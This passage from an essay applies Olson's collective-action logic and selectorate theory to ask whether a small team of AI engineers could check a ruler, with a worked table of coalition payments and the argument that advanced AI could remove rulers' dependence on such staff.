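Olson's argument applies less well to a check on a ruler, because most of the benefit goes to the public. If a handful of engineers prevented a coup, millions of people would gain, and each engineer's share of the benefit would be as small at a company of ten as at a company of a thousand. An engineer who refuses for the public's sake is probably acting on conscience, which Olson's calculation leaves out.

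The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in 1988 that when a benefit doesn't shrink as more people share it, larger groups can do better because they are more likely to include a few unusually committed people. Exposing a plot fits their argument because one person with the evidence can do it. A strike fits Olson's better, since many people have to make sacrifices for it and each can see who has gone back to work.

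Small groups can organise more easily, but this can also help a leader. Ten people who know each other well can agree to take part and share the rewards as easily as they can agree to refuse.

### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, explains how rulers treat the people they depend on. The selectorate is everyone who could help choose the ruler, such as all the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler with a large coalition can't afford to make every member rich, so he spends money on things that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools. A ruler with a small coalition can buy its support with private rewards and neglect the public.

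Supporters are most loyal when they are easy to replace. If a member deserts to a challenger, the challenger may later drop him for somebody else from the selectorate. His chance of keeping a place in the new coalition is roughly the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. A ruler who needs ten people and could choose them from 1,000 therefore has very loyal supporters.

A simplified version shows how much the ruler has to pay. Suppose he hands out only private rewards, and a challenger offers his whole budget once and then pays what the ruler did. If people value each year's income at 90% of the year before, the ruler can keep his coalition with this share of his budget:

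share = 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × coalition ÷ selectorate)

| People the ruler needs | People who could do the job | Share of the budget he must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 18% |
| 10 | 11 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

The ten engineers therefore have little bargaining power unless almost nobody else can do their jobs. A single spare engineer cuts their price nearly in half, so the number of substitutes matters more than the size of the team. Companies can add substitutes cheaply by training extra people or buying from a second supplier.

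Even when all ten are irreplaceable, they might not protect the public. The theory predicts that the ruler will make them very rich. Whether they would use their position to stop him from spying on everyone else depends on what they care about, and the theory assumes they mostly care about keeping their own rewards.

Several other assumptions fit AI companies badly. The ten engineers can bargain only if there is a challenger to join. OpenAI's staff had one in 2023, when Microsoft offered them jobs, but engineers at a single government project would not. The theory also treats everyone in the selectorate as interchangeable, but an engineer from outside would need months to learn the company's systems. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the theory's main statistical results disappeared after they controlled properly for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied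 with new tests that they said supported the theory.

Advanced AI would challenge the more basic assumption that every ruler needs at least some people. Ten engineers whom no other person can replace have the strongest position in the table, until AI learns to do their work. The ruler could then stop paying them, and refusing to work would no longer give them any power over the ruler.
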